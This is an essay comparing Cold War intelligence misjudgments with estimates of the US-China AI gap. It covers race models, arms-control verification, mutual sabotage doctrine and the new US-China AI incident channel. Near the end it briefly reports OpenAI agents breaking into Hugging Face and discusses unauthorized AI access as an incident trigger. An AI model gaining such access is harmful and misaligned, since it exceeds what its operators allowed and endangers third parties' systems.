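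In a 1976 book, Jervis contrasted two views of how conflicts start. Spiral theorists think each side exaggerates the other's hostility, so threats make things worse and reassurance helps. Deterrence theorists worry that an aggressor will underestimate the defender's resolve, so concessions encourage an attack. In the summer of 1939, for example, Hitler doubted that Britain would fight.

The two views recommend opposite policies, and a rival's behaviour often doesn't reveal which one applies, because a frightened state and a greedy one may both build up their forces. A government that misreads its rival either endangers itself by reassuring an aggressor or risks making an enemy of a frightened state by threatening it. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers are always in this dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. If he is right,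 better information could correct an exaggerated estimate of a rival's forces but would not remove the fear of what the rival might do later.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection published by the CIA, reprints the main American forecast, approved in February 1960, along with the numbers that later analysis established.

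| Date | Soviet ICBM launchers that existed | Air Force's forecast | Intelligence agencies' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

The agencies' forecast of Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. They were right that the missile worked, since they had monitored its tests. But it was too cumbersome to deploy widely, and Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few and wait for a better model. The agencies therefore misjudged Soviet deployment plans more than Soviet technology. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made the error worse by boasting in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs. A CIA paper that June stated the claim as fact.

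Several groups stood to gain from high estimates. A CIA memo, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), lists the previous year's forecasts for mid-1961: 200 missiles from the Air Force, 150 from the CIA and 50 from the Army and Navy. The Air Force wanted money for its missiles and bombers, while the Army and Navy competed with it for funding. This pattern suggests bias but doesn't prove dishonesty. Even the lowest forecast was 12 times too high. Senators who opposed President Eisenhower, including John F. Kennedy, used the supposed missile gap against him.

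Khrushchev also gained for a while, because bluffing about missiles cost less than building them. But the United States responded by starting or speeding up about a dozen weapons programmes. By 1961, and probably as early as 1959, the real missile gap favoured the United States.

Some analysts had doubts. Roland Inlow of the CIA calculated that a Soviet missile programme of the predicted size would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen any sign of them. The Air Force could reply that American U-2 spy planes had not photographed much of the country. Proving that the missiles didn't exist meant looking nearly everywhere they could be. Eisenhower had also stopped the U-2 flights for 16 months at the height of the dispute, partly because of Soviet protests.

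Satellites largely settled the argument. The first fully successful CORONA spy satellite, in August 1960, produced more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. That September the agencies' new estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), put the number of ICBM launchers at 10 to 25. The Air Force dissented, putting it at about 50. Both figures were still too high, but the agencies' new forecast of 75 to 125 for mid-1963 included the true number.

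The new evidence also supported the agencies' earlier estimate that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe. Soviet missiles were a real threat, but far fewer were aimed at the United States than Americans had feared.

### The first Soviet atomic bomb

American analysts had made the opposite mistake a decade earlier. According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), they first predicted in 1946 that the Soviet Union would produce an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 they considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest possible. They repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb five days later.

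The United States found out by sampling the air for radioactive debris. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, the flight that collected the debris went from Japan to Alaska on 3 September. The date the CIA had thought most likely was nearly four years too late. Its director argued that the agency had been wrong by only a few months, but that is true only of the earliest date it had considered possible.

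The analysts relied too heavily on one bottleneck, the supply of uranium ore. Pre-war surveys suggested that the Soviet Union had little good ore, and Western export controls were meant to keep it from getting ore and equipment elsewhere. The analysts also based their timetable on the American bomb project, without allowing enough for what Moscow could learn from spies, from German scientists, and from knowing that a bomb was possible.

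In early 1947 a secret source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use except making uranium metal, and the shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of the metal a month. The analysts confirmed that the calcium was suitable but trusted the old geological surveys more. Steury suggests that, as scientists, they may not have been used to relying on information from spies.

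In the missile case, analysts saw the Soviet Union still testing its first ICBM and wrongly inferred that it would deploy many. In the bomb case, they underestimated the Soviet Union because they assumed that a shortage they could measure would hold it back. The two cases don't support a general rule that governments exaggerate threats or that they miss them.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones on some tests, and news spread that it had cost less than $6 million to train. The investor Marc Andreessen called the model AI's Sputnik moment. Many investors concluded that AI companies would need far fewer chips than expected, and a week after the release Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, describes this as the largest one-day loss in American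 stock-market history.

The $5.6 million figure was for training V3, the model from which DeepSeek developed R1, and came from DeepSeek's December 2024 paper on V3. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip use by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. The paper stated that this covered only V3's official training and excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. DeepSeek later put the cost of the extra training for R1 at $294,000.

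Many people compared the cost of one training run, for DeepSeek's V3, with American companies' entire budgets. A fairer comparison is with the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4, which came out 21 months before V3. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed every eight months, as RAND estimates they did until 2023, matching GPT-4 would have cost about $13 million by V3's release. V3 cost less than that to train and was stronger than the original GPT-4. This was impressive engineering, but much closer to the existing trend than the market's reaction suggested.

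In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI called the $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data that DeepSeek obtained through distillation. If they mean the price of the answers, including it would make little difference. Even at the recent price of Anthropic's top model, 10 billion tokens would cost only $500,000. The objection is stronger if "true cost" includes what American companies spent on developing the models that produced the answers, but the agencies don't estimate that. They are right that $5.6 million is not the full cost of developing DeepSeek's model, though DeepSeek didn't claim in its paper that it was.

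DeepSeek's next major model caused much less alarm. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* judged that V4, released in April 2026, gave no evidence that Chinese companies were closing the gap.

### Estimates of China's lag

Analysts usually express the gap between American and Chinese AI models as the number of months since an American model was first about as good as the best Chinese one is now. The estimate depends on how they measure the models' capabilities.

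| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own paper on V4 | 3 to 6 months |
| Dozens of AI tests, as reported by 80,000 Hours | 6.5 months |
| American government evaluation of V4 | About 8 months |
| Prediction from computing power alone, as reported by 80,000 Hours | About 13 months |
| Government cyber test | No figure in months: V4 scored 32%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 71% |

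The government figures come from CAISI (2026), which ran 16 benchmarks on 35 models. It gave each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, choosing the scores that best fitted the results. In this method, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^(δ−θ)). On CAISI's published scale, every 200 points triple the odds of success. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving. V4 scored close to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

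DeepSeek's estimate is smaller mainly because it used different tests. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results and included some that developers could not have trained on. V4 beat Opus 4.6 by 97% to 92% on a public maths contest but lost by 44% to 60% on a private test of translating programs into another programming language. CAISI isn't a neutral party, and outsiders can't repeat a private test. But CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own result on a public science test, so the two estimates could differ without anyone having faked a score.

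The lag also varies widely between fields, which a single figure doesn't show. CAISI gives equal weight to cyber, software, science, reasoning and maths. The cyber result is more relevant to somebody worried about hacking, and the gap there is wide, although CAISI had to estimate V4's score from only some of the tasks. All of these tests compare released models, but companies often use their best models internally before releasing them, so the gap between the best existing models may be wider or narrower.

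The estimate from computing power predicts what a rival's models can do without measuring any of them. 80,000 Hours says the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. That number is uncertain, because Chinese companies also use smuggled chips, gaming cards and chips rented abroad. In 2025, for example, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. An analyst who counted only the chips that China can legally import could repeat the uranium mistake.

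Distillation may explain part of the difference between the predicted 13 months and the measured 6.5. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that distillation closes about half the gap, as much as if Chinese companies had four times as many chips. If having 16 times the computing power is worth 13 months, and each doubling is worth the same, having four times as much is worth 6.5 months, exactly the difference. This match is almost too good, and the estimate may include the effects of everything that computing power doesn't explain, such as good Chinese engineering, as well as distillation.

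Distillation also makes the lag harder to interpret. It transfers only some skills, so tests of those skills will overstate a model's general ability. And a company that stays six months behind by learning from American models might fall further back without them, so the lag doesn't show how long China would take to make the same progress alone.

As with the missiles, some people benefit from particular estimates. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that China is "nanoseconds behind", and he wants permission to sell more chips there. American companies that oppose regulation can argue that any delay would let China overtake them. 80,000 Hours favours slowing down if safety requires it, which is easier to defend if China depends on American help. An estimate can be correct even if it serves someone's interests, but Huang's claim is far outside the measured range. Most other estimates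 fall between three and eight months.

### How Chinese observers see the United States

Several leading Chinese developers think the United States is ahead. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that people often put the gap at one or two years, but that the real gap was between originality and imitation. At an event in January 2026, Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies less than a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.AI, said at the same event that the gap might be widening.

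These statements may be sincere, but the speakers also had reasons to be modest, since a company that appears to be behind can ask Beijing for more chips and money. Jervis points out that researchers must separate what people believe from what they want others to believe. Chinese military writers are also cautious about their own side. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University reviewed dozens of their articles in 2024 and found many complaints about technical obstacles to using AI in war.

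Chinese views of American intentions are darker. Wang Jisi, a scholar of American politics at Peking University, wrote in 2021 that many in China's elite believed the United States was trying to contain China out of fear and envy. This belief has some basis. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. He also described American export controls as narrow and meant for national security. A Chinese official could reasonably give more weight to the controls than to that explanation, just as Americans give more weight to China's policies than to its explanations of them.

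### When spying informs and when it misleads

Espionage can calm a rivalry by replacing guesses with facts. American leaders learned from satellites and Penkovskiy that they faced a handful of ICBMs instead of hundreds. Spies can sometimes correct errors about intentions too. In the early 1980s Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer working for Britain, reported that some Soviet leaders feared a surprise nuclear attack. British and American leaders had tended to dismiss such fears as propaganda, and his reports seem to have helped persuade them to take them seriously.

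Satellites would help less with AI than they did with missiles, because they can't show whether a laboratory has found a much more efficient training method. A human source or an intercepted message might reveal that. A report that a rival's secret project had failed could be just as useful, because it might prevent an expensive response.

Spying does little good if analysts disbelieve an accurate source, as they did with Bitterfeld, and it can do harm if they ask for evidence of only one thing. Gordievsky also described how Moscow ordered its officers in the West to look for signs of an attack, such as lights on late in government offices. Some officers sent alarming reports that they didn't believe themselves, which could then reinforce Moscow's fears. An agency that rewards its staff only for evidence of a secret Chinese or American breakthrough should expect the same result.

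A rival can also plant false information. In 1944 German intelligence trusted double agents in Britain and came to believe in an invented army opposite Calais. Germany kept strong forces near Calais for weeks after the Allies landed in Normandy. An AI company or government could leave false test results where a spy would find them, either to look strong and discourage a rival or to look weak and avoid export controls.

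Unproven spy claims mislead more subtly. 80,000 Hours opens with a New York Times report that American officials believe China recruited a woman to gather information and possibly push for sales of Nvidia's best chips. It concludes that the news "shows just how much China wants American chips". But the officials' belief is not proof, and the same article mentions that Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying a top Nvidia chip when Washington approved its sale in January. The public approval and Beijing's response are better evidence of what China wants than an allegation that outsiders can't check.

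## Secrecy, arms races and reassurance between rivals

Tighter security makes a model harder to steal, but it can also make the model's capabilities harder for a rival to judge. Some researchers fear that this uncertainty pushes states to race more recklessly. Others think security makes a race safer, because a leader has time to be careful if rivals can't steal its models.

### The argument that secrecy speeds up a race

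The argument against secrecy is that it leaves rivals unsure of each other's progress, so they assume the worst, then speed up and neglect safety. The argument fails if any of these steps does not hold.

Secrecy leaves rivals unsure about training methods and unreleased models, but outsiders can still see large data centres and test released models. A laboratory could also meet SL5, RAND's highest security level for protecting model weights, and still publish test results showing what its models can do. The argument that secrecy fuels arms races therefore applies mainly to secrecy about capabilities, and much less to guarding the weights.

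Rivals who are unsure of each other's progress sometimes assume the worst. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the example of the atomic bomb, which the United States built partly for fear of a German one. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to take the threat seriously, said in 1947 that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known the Germans would fail.

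Secrecy can also make a rival complacent. South Africa had secretly built six nuclear bombs by 1990. Washington was suspicious enough to stop selling it nuclear fuel, but Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that no country raced to respond because none knew how far South Africa had got. The United States also underestimated the Soviet satellite programme and made its own a priority only after Sputnik was in orbit. In AI, secrecy seems more likely to cause fear than complacency, since Washington and Beijing each already believe the other has a large and serious programme.

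A country that fears it is behind a rival often speeds up, as the United States did over the supposed missile gap, and it may not slow down when it learns the truth. In late 1944 American investigators in Europe found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards, but the project carried on at full speed. AI companies also compete for customers and investors, so American ones would probably hurry even if they knew exactly what every Chinese laboratory had.

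The evidence that racing makes people neglect safety is mostly suggestive. Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, feared that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and privately urged a delay. Calculations suggested this was very unlikely, and the project tested its first bomb while some scientists were still worried. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave some safety testers from months to days because of competitive pressure. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient. If pressure was the cause, it came mainly from companies such as Google and Meta, so more openness between the United States and China would not have removed it.

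### The argument that a protected lead buys time

If a company is six months ahead and thieves steal its model weights, it may have to choose between rushing out its next model and losing its position. A company that trusts its security can spend those months on testing.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) similarly accepted that if chip export controls and very strong security preserved the American lead, the US government could control the most advanced AI through domestic regulation, at least for a while, without a deal with China. They accepted this even though they hoped for ambitious international agreements. Both worked at the time for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of catastrophic risks from AI.

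A lead only improves safety if the leader uses the extra time to be more careful, and companies sometimes do. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about six months making it safer before release, when it had no close competitor. In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because it was so good at hacking. However, both companies were holding back a finished product, and neither example shows a leader slowing research on its next model, which would be a much bigger sacrifice.

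States have a poorer record of using a lead to be cautious. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945. In 1946 it proposed international control of the technology, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms, and the United States kept building bombs. It began fitting electronic locks against unauthorised use only in the 1960s. A government may also use its lead to get further ahead, as Sullivan's goal of "as large of a lead as possible" suggests. A protected lead gives the leader time to be cautious, but a leader that doesn't want to be cautious will need a law or other outside pressure.

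### The *Racing to the Precipice* model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to work out how many precautions a leading team can take without losing the race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest score wins, and a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The probability that the winner's AI works is equal to the winning team's safety level. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

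A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team values that outcome at 1 − E, where E is its "enmity" towards the rival. If E is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the second team can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Overtaking would be worth about s − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win would be worth (1 − E) × s, so overtaking is better whenever s is greater than Δ/E. The leader therefore has to keep its safety level at or below Δ/E to stay ahead. If Δ/E is at least 1, it can take full precautions.

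At an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70% risk of disaster. If a theft halves the lead, the risk rises to 85%. Both figures fall when the teams are less hostile:

| Risk of disaster | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.6 | Enmity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of 0.3 | 70% | 50% | 0% |
| Lead of 0.15, after a theft | 85% | 75% | 50% |

A theft can do harm even if the leader never finds out. At an enmity of 1, a leader that still believes it is 0.3 ahead would choose a safety level of 0.3. The thief, now only 0.15 behind, could overtake it with a safety level just below 0.15. The risk would again be about 85%, but the thief would be taking it. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models a related danger, in which a moderately hostile laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A theft could let it catch up.

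The percentages in *Racing to the Precipice* come from a simplified model and are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, that capabilities don't change during the race, and that each increase in safety slows a team by the same amount. They also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, that a disaster harms everyone equally, and that the teams can't negotiate. In reality, some safety work also makes a model more useful, so it may not slow a team much. The paper better supports the general claim that a leader with a hostile rival close behind has a reason to take fewer precautions.

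Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowing more about a race can make it more dangerous. Their formulas give these risks for two teams, before anyone knows how large the lead will be:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, capabilities from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities from 0 to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

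Teams are most careful when they know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because they can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would win the race or just make a likely victory more dangerous. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones take the biggest risks, but a weak team wins only if its rivals are weak too. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, two strong teams may discover that they are almost level, and then both cut corners.

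In the second row of the table, full knowledge is safer than private knowledge. A leader that knows it is ahead can relax a little, and a less hostile rival gains less by overtaking it. The first column no longer describes AI very well. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought researchers were almost completely ignorant of where they stood, because nobody knew which route would lead to powerful AI. Today's leading laboratories have a much better idea.

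### When information makes a race safer

Emery-Xu and colleagues dropped the assumption that the state with the highest score always wins. In their model of two states, the probability that a state wins is 1/(1 + e^(−m × d)), where d is the state's advantage in score, e is about 2.718, and m is the race's "decisiveness", or how much a small advantage matters. A state with an advantage of 0.3 wins 57% of the time if m is 1, 86% of the time if m is 6, and almost always if m is 20.

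When information is public, states compete less if they learn they are far apart, because the laggard has little chance of winning, but they cut corners to get ahead if they learn they are close. In the paper's main example, with an enmity of 0.9, public information is safer than private information when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above that.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a race, when nobody knows which ideas will work, and high near the end, when everyone knows what to build. Openness should therefore help most at the start. Governments' beliefs also matter, because a government that thinks it is close to winning may cut corners even if it is wrong.

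This is hard to apply to AI because nobody knows how to measure m. Most estimates put Chinese models only three to eight months behind American ones, and a small gap makes public information dangerous in a decisive race. If m rises as the race goes on, governments might want to be open now and secretive later, but they would have trouble withdrawing openness without alarming each other.

The paper also covers races in which both the winner's and the loser's tests can cause a disaster. Both sides then take less care, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions. AI development is probably closer to this version, since several companies test powerful models at the same time.

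The historical cases in the paper illustrate the model but do not test it. In one, Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous missile race by credibly revealing how few missiles it had. Doing so would also have shown a stronger enemy how few of those missiles could reach it.

### Why inspections are hard to agree on

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the security risks of monitoring have prevented many arms agreements. An agreement needs enough monitoring to catch cheating, but inspectors also see other things, such as how a base is defended, and some of them may be spies. If one side needs more monitoring to be reassured than the other can safely allow, no deal is possible, even if both would be better off with one.

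Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could count them. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, and checking them would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were.

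Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, who wanted access to the palaces where Saddam Hussein lived and to the security office that both hid the programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman think there would have been no war in 2003 without this conflict between transparency and security. That seems too strong, because some American officials wanted to remove Saddam whatever the inspectors found.

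The United States and the Soviet Union found a way round the problem in 1987, when they agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles. The US government had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive factories. It later proposed inspecting only one production site and devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the site was a banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

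AI, like aircraft and unlike battleships, has both civilian and military uses. The same chips can train a military model or a shopping assistant, and an inspector who examined a training run closely enough to tell the difference might learn the training method. Counting chips reveals much less. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that inspectors can monitor a few large plants that make nuclear bomb material more safely than all the military bases where someone might assemble a bomb. Limits on chips should therefore be easier to agree on than limits on what the chips compute.

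### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Rivals might also restrain each other without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. They argue that if one state tried to dominate the others with superintelligent AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that no state would try because it would expect this. They think states are already roughly in this position, because AI projects are fairly easy to spy on and attack.

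The rivals could respond in escalating steps: spying, secretly corrupting a training run, openly hacking a data centre or its power supply, and finally bombing the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make these steps clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. They also suggest building large data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

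The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine in which each side can retaliate after an attack. Rivals need more warning under MAIM because they have to sabotage a project before it succeeds. Critics, including the forecaster Peter Wildeford, doubt that rivals would know enough about each other's progress. If, for example, rivals noticed an attempt in time in 60% of cases and their sabotage worked in 70% of those, the attempt would still succeed 58% of the time, which might tempt an ambitious government.

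Spies would plausibly hear about a huge training run, because a big AI project has thousands of employees and many security weaknesses. They are less likely to hear about a more efficient training method that only a few dozen people know.

It is also unclear what should trigger sabotage, because every new model could be a step towards dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues are especially worried about AI that does AI research by itself, which at least gives rivals something specific to look for. Nuclear deterrence has also worked with some vague red lines, but it had decades to develop, and nobody yet knows how a government would react to a crippled training run. A government could mistake an accidental failure for sabotage or blame the wrong rival. Supporters of MAIM answer that a state that feared permanent domination might attack anyway, so it is better to set expectations beforehand.

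MAIM also conflicts with strong security because it works only if states can spy on and sabotage each other's data centres, which SL5 is meant to prevent. Thiergart and colleagues expect some attackers to want to stop a rival from getting advanced AI. If one state came close to finishing an SL5 facility, its rivals might attack while they still could. Hendrycks and colleagues want good security against terrorists and criminals, which capable states could presumably still overcome. But if foreign states can sabotage a data centre, they may also be able to steal from it.

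MAIM is more convincing as a warning that states may be tempted to sabotage each other's AI than as a reliable way to keep the peace.

### Checking without exposing secrets

Scher and Thiergart describe ways to check a rival's AI work that reveal less than a full inspection. The simplest is for inspectors to visit declared data centres, count the chips and leave cameras to make sure none are removed.

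New chips could also prove their rough location remotely by answering signals from known servers. A reply that arrives within 2 milliseconds must come from within 300 kilometres of the server, because no signal travels faster than light. The rival would learn where the chip was but not what it was doing. The weak point is the secret key that identifies the chip, since anyone who extracted it could answer from somewhere else.

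Checking what chips are doing is harder. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) mentions a proposal to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't return a solution in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which protects the owner's secrets but also means the auditor can't tell training from answering customers' questions.

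A data centre could instead keep a record of the work its chips do and let inspectors verify a share of it. If it has 10,000 chips, they can run for 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 95% of those hours, the remaining 360,000 a month would take nearly eight months to match the total DeepSeek used to train V3. With 100,000 chips, the unexplained 5% would reach that total in just over three weeks, so larger sites need much more complete checks.

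Inspectors could check the register by repeating a sample of the work in a data centre that both governments trust not to leak it. They would need to learn only whether the results matched. Each side would suspect the other of tampering with the chips or bribing the guards, so Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order". It might still be easier to open to inspection than a working laboratory, because it would contain few secrets before the checks began. SL5 measures such as isolated networks and signed code could also help secure it.

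One of the more promising methods limits how much data can move between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips might have fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection would be enough for answering questions in text, but not for contributing efficiently to a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to any code. The limit would also make the model's weights harder to steal, so it could protect the owner as well as reassure its rival.

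Governments might also want to test each other's models. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip, could run a test that both sides had approved without showing either side the other's data. Irregular and others recommend these environments for guarding model weights. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a capable state. They also recommend staff interviews and whistleblower protections, which need no new hardware.

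In November 2024 they judged that the vast majority of these methods needed years of development, though closer physical inspection could often replace missing technology. One device, a tamper-resistant processor that monitors an AI chip's work, could probably be designed and tested in under two years and added to existing chips. The problem gets harder over time as better algorithms reduce the number of chips a banned model would need, and as techniques for training one model across many small sites improve.

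Belfield is optimistic because few companies make the necessary equipment. Many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, while the nuclear-related goods he uses for comparison each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He proposes an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Only countries that follow the new agency's rules would be allowed to import the most advanced chips. Chinese officials might well see that as another form of the export controls they already oppose.

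### The American-Chinese dialogue

Export controls have disrupted talks before. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that when officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Sullivan told the newspaper that Chinese officials see any American proposal for limits "as being a trap". In November 2024 the two governments agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but they set up no way to check compliance.

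The incoming Trump administration showed little interest in continuing, according to Sullivan. But Mythos's hacking ability alarmed American and Chinese officials, and in May 2026 they began to discuss an emergency channel.

On 25 September, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese government confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which match closely except for the dialogue's name. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, and the Chinese government calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

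The announcements left most of the details open. InfoCom, a Greek technology news site (2026), noted that the channel had no starting date, no list of incidents that would justify using it and no agreement on what each side would share.

In November Treasury Secretary Bessent said the US-China dialogue had begun and was meant partly to prevent misunderstandings. He also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. On 12 November EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the alert channel as still in development. It is unclear whether the formal exchange planned for November took place.

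The channel could be most useful after an accident that looks like an attack. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese company instead, Beijing might have suspected an American intelligence operation. A quick warning from Washington could have helped, but Beijing might have doubted it, since a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. Sharing the agents' records would have been more convincing but could have revealed how the model works.

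Washington also can't warn Beijing about an incident that a company hasn't reported. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology-policy specialist Paul Triolo says both governments would first need to require their AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to tell each other. He suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. Chan's threshold would produce fewer warnings than Triolo's and might exclude a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

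Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be about as much as current relations allow. He argues that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. An incident channel is easier to accept than limits on training because it doesn't require either side to open its laboratories or slow its research.

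A communication channel between rivals is useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that it said was used for spying, China declined the American defence secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart.
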